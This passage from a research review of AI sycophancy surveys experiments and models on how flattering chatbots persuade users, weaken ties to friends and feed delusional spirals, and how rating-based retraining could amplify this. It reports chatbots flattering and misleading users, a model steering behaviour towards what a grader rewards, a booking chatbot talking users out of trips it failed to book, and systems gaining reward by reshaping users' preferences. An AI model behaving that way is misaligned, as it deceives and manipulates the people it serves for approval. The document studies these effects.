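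This is the best evidence so far that training can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks will score well. It counts against a strong reading of Turner's argument, in which reward shapes behaviour but the learner seldom considers reward itself. But it does not show that o3 valued the score for its own sake, because a model might treat the grader's preferences as the best guide to what the task requires. A reader of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* on the forum LessWrong also pointed out that these versions of o3 had no safety training. In some tests, the preferences attributed to OpenAI's leadership were odd ones about quotation marks or programming style, which a model might have had little reason to follow.

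The experiment has two further limits as evidence about human approval. Its example used an automatic grader that checks whether a task is done, rather than a person who likes or dislikes an answer. The documents also changed which behaviour would earn a high score, whereas outcome devaluation would make the score itself worthless. A closer equivalent would be to give a sycophantic model documents saying that its developer had stopped using people's ratings, then test it on short stories without any further training. If it flattered the writers less, its flattery had depended on the ratings still being used. Flattering them as much as before would be more like a rat continuing to press a lever for food it no longer wants.

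## How does approval from a model change the people who receive it?

A man quarrels with his sister and asks a chatbot whether he owes her an apology. The chatbot replies that his reaction was reasonable and that he is entitled to some distance. This approval could change him in several ways. He may enjoy it and bring his next quarrel to the chatbot too, which would be reinforcement. He may decide that his sister was at fault because the chatbot mentioned only the points in his favour, which would be persuasion by selected evidence. Or his standards for other people may change, so that he starts to find his friends hard work by comparison because they interrupt, disagree and need to hear the background first.

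Reinforcement, persuasion and changed standards each need their own evidence, though discussions of sycophancy often don't distinguish them. Reinforcement would show up in which behaviors people repeat, persuasion in what they believe after a conversation, and changed standards in how they rate the people around them.

### Approval after a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on quarrels like this one, with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the Reddit readers. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two GPT-4o chatbots for eight rounds of live chat.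 According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

Participants then rated how right they thought they were, how willing they were to repair the conflict (such as by apologising or changing their behaviour), and how likely they were to use the same adviser again. The table shows the estimated effect of the affirming reply compared with the critical one, on a seven-point scale.

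| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to repair | Likely to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants who imagined a dilemma also wrote a message to the other person in it. They apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after the chatbot's critical reply and 50% after an affirming one. People trusted the affirming chatbot 6 to 9% more, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust.

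The 13% rise in intention to use the chatbot again, which other papers often quote, is a rise in the average rating. It doesn't mean that 13% more people came back, because nobody had the chance to.

Making the reply warmer or labelling it as human made no clear difference to how much it changed people's judgement of the quarrel. People trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human, but the affirming reply swayed them about as much when they thought it came from an AI. This suggests that people were responding to the verdict and the reasons for it more than to friendliness. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. So the experiments seem to be mainly about persuasion.

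The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the experiments had no neutral adviser. The gap between the two chatbots could mean that the affirming one made people more self-righteous, that the critical one made them humbler, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they left out a neutral reply because people often read one as quiet approval. In the live chat, also, nobody independent judged who was in the wrong. The researchers chose ambiguous disputes with fairly low stakes, so some participants who felt no need to apologise may have been right.

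A later experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* did use a neutral chatbot. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead them to blame the other person more or to consider that person's perspective less. The two results are compatible, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right, but the later result is a reason to suspect that the critical chatbot produced part of the earlier effect.

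### How a fair-minded person can be misled

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove that a sycophantic chatbot can persuade users without appealing to their vanity. Their imaginary user has no wish to be right and revises beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

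Suppose a user has to find the rule behind sets of three numbers, and the first set is 2-4-6. The user thinks there is a 60% chance that the rule is "even numbers that rise by two" and a 40% chance that it is "any even numbers", which is the true rule. The user tells a chatbot the narrower rule, and it offers 8-10-12. The user treats this set as a random example of the true rule. Every example would fit the narrower rule if that rule were true, but suppose only one in ten would fit if any even numbers were allowed. The new set then seems ten times as likely under the narrower rule, so the odds on that rule rise from 1.5 to 15, or a probability of 94%. A second set of the same kind raises the probability to over 99%. But the chatbot chose both sets to match the user's guess and would have done so whatever the rule was, so they are not evidence about the rule.

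Most users become more confident, but the average belief across many users doesn't change. In the proof, users name each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it, so 60% name the narrower rule and see a set that fits it. The other 40% name "any even numbers" and see a set drawn from all even numbers, which usually rules out the narrower rule. After one round, the average belief in the narrower rule is still 60%. If every user had seen a fair sample of even numbers instead, it would have dropped to about 9%.

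Batista and Griffiths then had 557 people play this game with GPT-5.1. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Sets the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
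| Whatever an ordinary chatbot chose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot, which had no instructions about which sets to choose, as with the one designed to confirm their guesses. In a fifth group, where the chatbot had to praise the user's thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule. Each group had only about 100 people, so most of the differences among the lower figures could be chance, but the difference between 5.9% and 29.5% is too large for that. The large fall in confidence among people who saw random sets was mostly justified, since seven in ten of them still had the wrong rule. In that group, 16% left before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sets, but that is too few to explain a gap of 66 points.

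The experiment is less conclusive than the proof on whether users need to be biased. People playing this kind of game tend to look for cases that fit their guess, so the participants may already have been biased. The puzzle also took only five minutes, had nothing at stake, and was about even numbers, which few people have strong feelings about.

### Slanted advice can still help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included a group who made up their minds without a chatbot, which the quarrel experiments and the number game lacked. In the study, 1,510 US adults each did ten tasks from a set of thirty that social scientists often use, such as estimating a tax bill, choosing investments and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided straight away, or after about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot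 or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. 62% of the considerations it raised favoured what the user was already inclined to do. The researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and each also gave more support than opposition on average.

The ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. It narrowed the average gap between them by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap among people who had no chat. If people had taken its advice at face value, the gap should have widened. In the money-sharing task, someone inclined to give a lot would have given more, and someone inclined to give little would have given less. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

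In the seven tasks with a correct answer, the advice also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. For the other 23 tasks, a smaller gap doesn't mean better choices. If a generous person gives a little less and a stingy one gives a little more, neither has corrected a mistake. People did feel surer that they had chosen well for themselves, but the number game shows that this feeling can be poor evidence of a good choice.

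Making the chatbot more sycophantic removed most of the convergence. When the chatbot was instructed to be encouraging, 77% of the considerations it raised came from the user's side, and the gap between the two sides was about the same as with no chat. It also gave the right answer less often in the tasks that had one. Sycophancy therefore did push people towards their existing leanings, but in the ordinary chatbot something else outweighed this effect.

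Conlon and Schwardmann think the other factor was information, together with users' allowance for the chatbot's slant. If a friend calls everything you cook delicious, you learn to take "quite nice" as criticism. Similarly, people who are used to chatbots may expect support and pay attention to how much they get. In the researchers' mathematical model, users who correctly anticipate the slant can correct for it and keep the information, so only unexpected sycophancy does damage. This fits their finding that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who use AI at least weekly. The explanation is tentative because people's experience with chatbots wasn't randomly assigned, and frequent users may differ in other ways.

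If people can correct for sycophancy, warning them about it might help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* tested this in 2026 by comparing three kinds of label with no label. The labels changed how people saw the chatbot but not how much it swayed them. Perhaps people who already correct for sycophancy gain nothing from a label, or perhaps people who know about it still can't tell how much to correct. In the quarrel experiments, too, distrusting an AI adviser did little to protect people from its advice.

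### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared sycophancy with different things. In the number game, the alternative to a confirming chatbot was random examples of the true rule. In the quarrel experiments, it was a chatbot that condemned the user. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, it was no advice at all. A slanted adviser can be better than none and worse than a fair one. Without further examples, the people who played with the ordinary chatbot in the number game might have done just as badly but not become falsely confident.

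The chatbots also differed in how much information they could add. A chatbot can read a whole tax problem and do the calculation, so even a flattering one may supply the number the user needs. In the number game, the chatbot's examples were the only new evidence, and they came from the part of the evidence the user already had in mind. When the man asks about his sister, the chatbot has only his account of the quarrel. It can remind him that she may see it differently, but it can't know what she would say.

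People may also have more to protect in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral tasks and the rest, which seems to count against this idea, but their moral tasks involved things like sharing money, contributing to a common fund and paying for a carbon offset. None asked people whether they had treated someone badly. The researchers expect that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions tied to a person's identity.

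*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as showing that standard models had no effect on attitudes, while models explicitly told to agree or disagree sometimes did. Ordinary sycophancy may therefore have less effect than the more extreme chatbots in these experiments, at least on opinions that people have held for years.

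### Do other people start to seem harder work?

A sycophantic chatbot might change what people expect from friends even if it doesn't change their opinions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* tests this in a series of experiments. In the first, 228 people said they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second, with 391 people, users rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one for understanding and reassurance, but no higher for practical advice.

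A further 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two chatbots, then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected it would take more effort to make the other person understand. They also felt less need for the conversation, because they had already talked the matter through. Both effects were small, at 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, and participants were predicting a conversation they had not had.

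The main study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal topics with it in 12 sessions, and the topics tended to involve something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Because ordinary models tend to affirm people, the researchers used a second model to remove any validation from the neutral chatbot's replies.

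Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from those close to them. People still preferred those close to them, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those with a sycophantic chatbot than among those with a neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70), but they did not spend less time with others or feel less understood by them.

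These differences are between the sycophantic chatbot and the neutral one; the paper's main text doesn't report the same comparisons with the challenging chatbot. People felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by either alternative, felt better after talking to it, and intended more strongly to follow its advice. They were surer of their own views than people who used the challenging chatbot, but no surer than people who used the neutral one. So sycophancy seems to have changed how people felt about the adviser more than how certain they were, which is another sign that persuasion and changed standards are separate effects.

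The evidence for changed standards is promising but limited. The team preregistered satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, and the difference is a fifth of a point. The people without a chatbot did not take the weekly surveys, so it is unclear whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and then persisted, so more weeks might not make it larger.

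The researchers suggest that people were less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as the people in their lives did. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by others than by the chatbot, while in the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13. The smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers only assigned which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt, so a disappointing week with friends could also have made the chatbot seem more understanding.

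### Logs from people who came to harm

All these experiments used ordinary volunteers and fairly mild topics. For the most serious cases, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from real conversations involving 19 people whose chatbot use had gone badly wrong. Some believed they had made great scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One user died by suicide. Another began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that it was a living version of a character.

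The team wrote descriptions of 28 kinds of message and had an AI model label the logs. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, and 37.5% attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. One person, for example, was told that an insight was the kind of thing that becomes worth billions. Such a message praises the user, and someone wondering whether their theory is sound may also take it as evidence that it is. The logs therefore help describe how reinforcement and persuasion might combine in one conversation.

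These logs can't be used to estimate how often such harm occurs. Moore and colleagues recruited people who said that a chatbot had harmed them, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs with no sign of delusion. The 19 participants could come from a hundred similar cases or a hundred thousand. The percentages are shares of messages, and a few people who wrote tens of thousands of messages account for much of the total. The study also has no comparison logs from people who weren't harmed. If those people's chatbots were equally sycophantic, the 70% figure would be typical of chatbots in general, and something else would have to explain why these 19 people fared so badly.

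The direction of cause is just as uncertain. Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot told users how important they or their ideas were. Such messages may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation are likely to invite them and would probably have kept talking anyway. The labels also add some error, since the AI model that assigned them agreed with the majority of human judges on about 78% of the messages checked by the team.

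### Do people come back for approval?

The experiments show that approving replies can persuade people, and they provide early evidence of a small change in standards. There is much less evidence of reinforcement, the effect that would make a chatbot's approval most similar to a like on social media. To demonstrate it, researchers would have to let people decide when to use a chatbot, vary its approval at random, and measure how soon people returned or whether they repeated the conduct it had praised. Attendance in the three-week study is not evidence of reinforcement, because the researchers set the schedule and paid a bonus to people who completed all 12 sessions.

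*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tracked people's preferences over 20 daily sessions with models that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. This design is well suited to testing whether people like a model more as they use it. But people may prefer a model without returning to it, and a model can seek a relationship without approving of anything the person does.

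The sycophancy team had 500 people talk briefly to unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then choose one to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, although that difference could be chance. They did not ask for a chatbot more often in the tasks where its advice did least to narrow the gap.

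The two results are compatible if people like roughly the amount of approval that chatbots already give. The first compared a sycophantic chatbot with one with all validation removed, and the second compared an ordinary, already sycophantic chatbot with a more sycophantic one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* fits this pattern, because people gave an ordinary chatbot about the same ratings for respect, satisfaction and trust as two deliberately sycophantic ones. They also talked just as long to the less popular chatbot that put accuracy first, averaging 3.6 exchanges per discussion, compared with 3.3 for the most sycophantic version.

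## What happens when people and models learn from each other's approval?

People who use an agreeable chatbot may come to want more agreement, and a company that trains on their ratings may then make its next chatbot more agreeable still. This effect could fade after a round or two or keep growing, depending on how much of a change remains after one full round.

### A two-variable model

The model below is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the numbers in it. Let x be how agreeable the chatbot is, and let h be people's appetite for agreement, meaning how much higher they rate an agreeing answer than a correction. Four constants link them:

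- a is how strongly training on ratings turns appetite into agreeableness.
- b is how strongly the rest of the training, such as rewards for accuracy, pulls agreeableness back down.
- c is how strongly an agreeable chatbot raises people's appetite.
- d is how strongly the rest of life pulls appetite back to its starting level, h0.

The rates of change are then

rate of change of x = a × h − b × x

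rate of change of h = c × x − d × (h − h0)

Both are zero when x = (a/b) × h and h = h0 + (c/d) × x. Putting the first equation into the second gives

h = h0 / (1 − G), where G = ac/(bd)

G is the loop gain, the fraction of a change in one party that returns to it after passing through the other. Suppose people start by rating agreeing answers 10 points higher than corrections, and G is 0.5. Training a chatbot on those ratings makes it more agreeable, which raises people's preference for agreement by 5 points. Each retraining then adds half as much as the last, first 2.5 points and then 1.25, so the preference approaches 20 points, twice its starting level. With G at 0.3, the preference settles at about 1.4 times its starting level, and with G at 0.8 it settles at 5 times.

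When G is 1, every round adds another 10 points, and when G is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The equations don't limit this growth, but a chatbot can't agree with more than 100% of users' mistakes, and a rating can't go above the top of its scale. Near those limits, a further rise in appetite barely changes the chatbot, so G falls below 1 and the growth levels off.

G could also be negative. Some people find flattery irritating, and if more of it makes them want less of it, c is negative. With G at −0.5, appetite settles at two thirds of its starting level.

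A similar calculation appears in research on forecasts that change what they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast:

chance of heads = 50% + μ + ε × (forecast − 50%)

If engineers keep refitting the forecast to the latest results, it settles at 50% + μ/(1 − ε), so ε corresponds to G. The paper's general theorem uses the product of how far the data move when the model changes and how strongly the refitted model reacts to that movement. If the product is below 1, retraining settles at a single stable point. Otherwise it may never settle, though it need not grow without limit. In one example, the outcome is always the opposite of the forecast, so the forecast flips between 0 and 1 forever. The theorem assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped measure of error, which large language models don't have, so it can't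 give a safe value of G for a chatbot.

### Simulated people and fixed chatbots

Most published models of the loop let the person change but hold the chatbot's sycophancy fixed. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate a person who starts out undecided between a true and a false answer, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

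1. The person voices one of the two answers, with a probability equal to their belief in it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically, making whatever claim best supports the person's stated view, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise it reports one of the facts at random.
4. The person updates their belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot picked a fact at random.

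Each message in favour of the false answer multiplies the person's odds on it by 1.5. If they hear 12 more messages for it than against it, their belief in it rises from 50% to over 99%, which the researchers count as a catastrophic spiral.

The simulation ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, significantly more common even when π was 10%, and happened in half of conversations when π was 100%. False claims caused more spirals when they followed the person's opinion than when the chatbot made them up at random.

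Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was a chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which ones. This reduced spirals but did not end them, because a fully sycophantic chatbot can still give someone who voices the false answer more support than opposition without lying. At least one of the two facts it chooses between supports that answer 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact picked at random.

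The other remedy was to make the person aware that the chatbot may be sycophantic, so that they estimate π from its replies. Spirals became much rarer, but were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 10% and 50%. They declined at higher values because the person could tell from the constant agreement that the chatbot was sycophantic. Even with both remedies together, the rate of spirals rose with π. When the person was wary, a chatbot that selected which truths to tell caused more spirals than one that made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

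The simulated person hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, which makes spirals more likely than they would be for someone who also talks to a doctor. The person's beliefs change during the simulation, but their taste for agreement has no role in it.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, include that taste and find a tipping point. They measure belief by its log-odds, H, which is 0 when the person is undecided. For someone with no prior leaning either way,

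rate of change of H = echo × flattery × H − 2r × sinh(H)

Echo is how strongly the chatbot repeats the person's view, flattery is how much the person likes that, and r is how readily they change their mind when left alone. The function sinh(H) is almost equal to H when H is small but grows exponentially when H is large. A slight leaning therefore fades if echo × flattery is less than 2r and grows if it is greater.

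The ratio of echo × flattery to 2r works like a loop gain. When it is below 1, the person returns to being undecided. When it is higher, a slight leaning grows until the person is 74% confident at a ratio of 1.2, or 90% confident at a ratio of 2. This happens whether the person first leaned towards the truth or away from it. The exponential term makes the growth level off, which doesn't happen in the two-variable model.

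The full model includes random evidence, which can move a belief from one side to the other. Strong evidence from reliable sources can bring a person out of a delusion. But if the chatbot picks true evidence to suit the person's view, that evidence adds to the gain. This agrees with Chandra and colleagues' simulations of truthful chatbots.

In *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti model many such people in a social network. A few well-connected "teachers" move steadily towards the truth and pull others with them. In the equations, contact with teachers subtracts from the gain, so enough contact can remove the trap. The paper also finds that a few quick teachers can free the network sooner than many slow ones on the same budget. This result depends on defining the budget as the teachers' reach multiplied by their speed, and on the teachers starting out badly wrong.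 None of the values in either paper come from measurements of real people.

### When the chatbot learns too

Gallacher's *When Conformity Becomes Structural* (2026) extends Chandra and colleagues' model by making the chatbot's sycophancy change with user satisfaction. As Ghosh and colleagues describe the results, spirals then develop faster, and sycophancy can emerge from the interaction itself. This version is closer to training on thumbs-ups because what pleases the user now changes the chatbot's later behaviour.

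*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which a model and its users both learn. In each round, the model generates several outputs, users tend to pick the ones closest to their tastes, and engineers retrain the model on the picks. Users' tastes then drift towards what the retrained model typically produces.

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's answers agree with the user and 40% correct them, and users' tastes match that mix. Users choose between two answers at a time, and their tastes moderately influence their choices. When one answer agrees and the other corrects, they pick the agreeing one 55% of the time. Retraining the chatbot on their picks raises the share of agreeing answers to 62%. Users' tastes then shift towards the new mix, so they pick agreeing answers slightly more often in the next round, and the share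 keeps rising towards 100%.

Wei and colleagues prove that when training uses only such picks, any kind of output with a large enough initial share eventually takes over. Frank answers would also take over if they had started at 60%. The final state is therefore weak evidence of what people originally wanted.

If enough of the training data comes from a fixed reference set, the system settles at the same point wherever it starts. Suppose half of each training set came from a reference set split evenly between agreement and correction. The chatbot's share of agreement would fall from 60% to 56% in the first round and then approach 50%. In this example, the reference data must make up more than a fifth of each training set to have this effect. A reference set full of flattery would also stabilize the system, but at a high level of flattery.

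The researchers confirmed the pattern with image generators and GPT-2, an early language model. These results don't show whether real people's tastes follow what they see as readily as the equations assume.

### Changing the judge

In the two-variable model, people's growing appetite is a side effect of training. It can also become a way to earn reward, because a system that maximises future approval may do best by making people easier to please.

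Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 points but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. Showing him none scores 0. Over two rounds, the loss and the gain cancel. Over three or more, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's approval at each moment will convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

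Judging everything by Bob's original preferences protects him in this case. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep steering him toward conspiracy theories even if he began to doubt them. Updating the reward model might not help, because a converted Bob would sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories. Delayed ratings of personal advice can fail for the same reason.

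Shortening the period over which the system adds up rewards removes some of these incentives, because the system no longer gains from slow persuasion. It can also create new ones, such as an incentive to show clickbait, because the system counts the immediate clicks but not the later loss of trust. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a flaw in each. Some reward unwanted influence, and others are so restrictive that the best policy is often to do nothing. Their own proposal permits only influence that every possible version of the person would accept, so the system would have to leave Bob alone.

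The coin example has the same problem. With μ at 20 percentage points and ε at 0.25, repeated refitting settles on a forecast of 77% heads, which is accurate. A forecaster that accounted for its own influence on the coin would predict 90%. The coin would then land heads only 80% of the time, but the average error would be smaller because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

In standard RLHF, raters usually judge one answer at a time, so a model has little chance to learn to influence people over weeks. Rewarding long conversations or return visits would give it more. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot had already learned a smaller form of influence, talking users out of trips it had failed to book.

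### A loop of judgements

The best-controlled experiments on a human–AI loop don't involve approval. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

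New participants then judged each set of faces before seeing the network's answer. Their rate of "more sad" answers rose from a baseline of 50% to 61% in the last block of trials. When the researchers put people in the network's place, the bias didn't grow at either step.

The network amplified the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with 3% switched to "sad", it learned a bias of exactly 3 points. When they trained it on random labels with the same slight bias toward "sad", it classified every set as sad because that bias was the only pattern to learn. People also trusted the network more than they trusted other people, changing their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network and 11% of disagreements with a person. Telling participants that the network's answers came from a human weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

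These figures give a rough estimate of between 2 and 4 for the loop gain. The network was trained on answers with a bias of 3 points, and people who then worked with it showed a bias of 6 points on average over the session, or 11 by the end. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the new answers. If they had, and the ratios had held, the bias would have grown until it saturated, but the ratios might well have changed. People working alone also lost most of their bias with practice, a natural correction that would count towards d.

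The loop passed on judgements. Participants learned what to answer, and nobody rewarded the network for pleasing them. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can grow by passing through a machine, but it does not show that a desire for agreement would grow the same way. Improvements can also spread through this kind of loop. In another of the experiments, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate themselves.

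### Influence inside a conversation

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how people and models influence each other in real use. The researchers reanalysed the chat logs of the 19 people with delusions whom Moore and colleagues had studied. They used an AI model to mark each message that endorsed a delusion, and a statistical model to estimate how much each such message raised the odds of more and how quickly that influence faded.

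| Direction of influence | Half-life, in turns | Average increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| User to the same user | 2.4 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 2.5 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first and lasted longer. The statistical model fitted the logs significantly worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

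The largest average influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A delusional message from the chatbot roughly tripled the odds that it would send another. The two-variable model has no term for this influence. After calling an idea revolutionary, a chatbot tends to stay consistent with what it has written, even if the user adds nothing new. In the same logs, Moore and colleagues found that 36.3% of the chatbots' messages summarised what the user had said, often as a step towards a grander claim. Starting a new conversation should end this influence, unless the chatbot's stored memory includes the idea.

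As in the earlier study, the logs alone are not enough to establish what caused what. The marking was also imperfect, since human judges agreed with only two thirds of the AI model's decisions to mark a user message as delusional. The chatbots were not learning from approval during these conversations, so the estimates provide little evidence about a and b.

### When constant praise stops working

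The theory of reward prediction errors suggests that the loop slows as people come to expect the praise. Suppose the woman with the garden pictures usually gets praise worth 5 points from her friends, and expects it. She begins to show every picture to a chatbot, whose praise is always worth 9. The first reply exceeds her expectation by 4 points. If each reply moves her expectation a tenth of the way towards what she received, the difference falls to 1.4 points after ten replies and 0.2 after thirty. By then the praise reinforces almost nothing, though it is still worth 9 points.

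But she now expects nearly 9. When a friend gives the usual 5, the prediction error is almost −4, where it used to be zero, so showing pictures to friends has become disappointing.

If she keeps getting praise from both the chatbot and her friends, her expectation settles at the average. When half the praise comes from the chatbot, the average is 7, so each chatbot reply exceeds her expectation by 2 points and each friend's comment falls short by 2. When nine tenths comes from the chatbot, the average is 8.6, so each chatbot reply exceeds her expectation by only 0.4 and each friend's comment falls short by 3.6. The more she uses the chatbot, the less its praise reinforces her and the more her friends' praise disappoints her.

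In the two-variable model, this could raise or lower the gain. Fading reinforcement would lower c. But if disappointment led her to see less of her friends, d would fall too, because friends who disagree with her help limit her appetite for agreement. G would rise if d fell proportionally more than c.

All this assumes that she has a single expectation for all praise. If she instead expects 9 from the chatbot and 5 from her friends, the chatbot's praise still stops reinforcing her, but her friends' praise doesn't disappoint her. In the three-week experiment, users of a sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their social lives. This is consistent with a single expectation, but nobody measured what those users expected. A direct test would give people a week of either constant praise or more moderate replies from a chatbot, then the same lukewarm comment from a stranger.

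Constant approval weakens the model's learning too. If a user gives every answer a thumbs-up, the ratings don't distinguish better answers from worse ones, so training on them can't favour the better ones.

### Slow loops and shared models

People can react to praise at once, but a chatbot's parameters change only when the company retrains it. Even if retraining keeps up with people's tastes, the whole system settles slowly when the gain, G, is high. Suppose that with a fixed chatbot, people's appetite would move halfway to its resting level in six months. With retraining and a G of 0.8, moving halfway would take six months divided by 1 − G, or two and a half years. A one-year trial would then show only about a quarter of the eventual change, so the most worrying loops could look harmless for a long time.

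People also differ in how quickly they respond. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) extends the theory of retraining to populations whose response depends on their current state, including groups that adapt at different speeds, and gives conditions under which retraining still converges.

A chatbot with a hundred million users barely responds to any one of them. The loop through training runs through their average appetite, and everyone who uses the chatbot gets the result. If all users respond equally to agreeableness, each person's appetite rises by

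G/(1 − G) × average starting appetite

If G is 0.5 and the average starting appetite for agreement is 10 points, everyone's appetite rises by 10 points. Someone who started at zero ends up at 10, the original average, even if they have never rated an answer.

The loop is hard to detect because users share one model. An experiment on a few thousand users can measure how a chatbot changes them, but their ratings are too few to change the chatbot. An average across users can also hide a larger effect on a vulnerable group. If a model learns to recognise susceptible users and treat them differently, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, that group has its own loop. A gain of 0.8 would multiply the group's appetite by 5, while a gain of 0.2 would multiply everyone else's by 1.25.

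*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) offers some evidence of change across a whole population. It studied WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found drops in the diversity of concepts that coincided with new model versions. The paper describes this as partial support for its theory that feedback loops between people and models entrench false beliefs. But new versions may also attract different users and tasks, and less varied conversation does not show that people want more agreement.

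### Lowering and measuring the gain

Each remedy for sycophancy affects a different part of the loop:

| Remedy | Effect in the two-variable model | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Give users' ratings less weight | Lowers a | Also discards useful complaints |
| Penalise agreement with false beliefs | Lowers x, but lowers a only if engineers adjust the penalty as appetite grows | Needs a reliable detector |
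| Stay close to a fixed base policy or reference set | Raises b | Fails if each release becomes the next starting point |
| Collect ratings after the outcome is known | Lowers a when bad advice comes to light | The advice may have changed the judge |
| Warn users about sycophancy | Should lower c | Labels did not reduce the chatbot's influence when researchers tested them |
| Spend time with people who disagree | Raises d | Companies have little control over it |

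Halving a or c halves G, and so does doubling b or d. Halving G helps most when G is high. Cutting it from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the final appetite from 5 times its starting level to 1.7 times, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 makes little difference.

Researchers could estimate G with four measurements:

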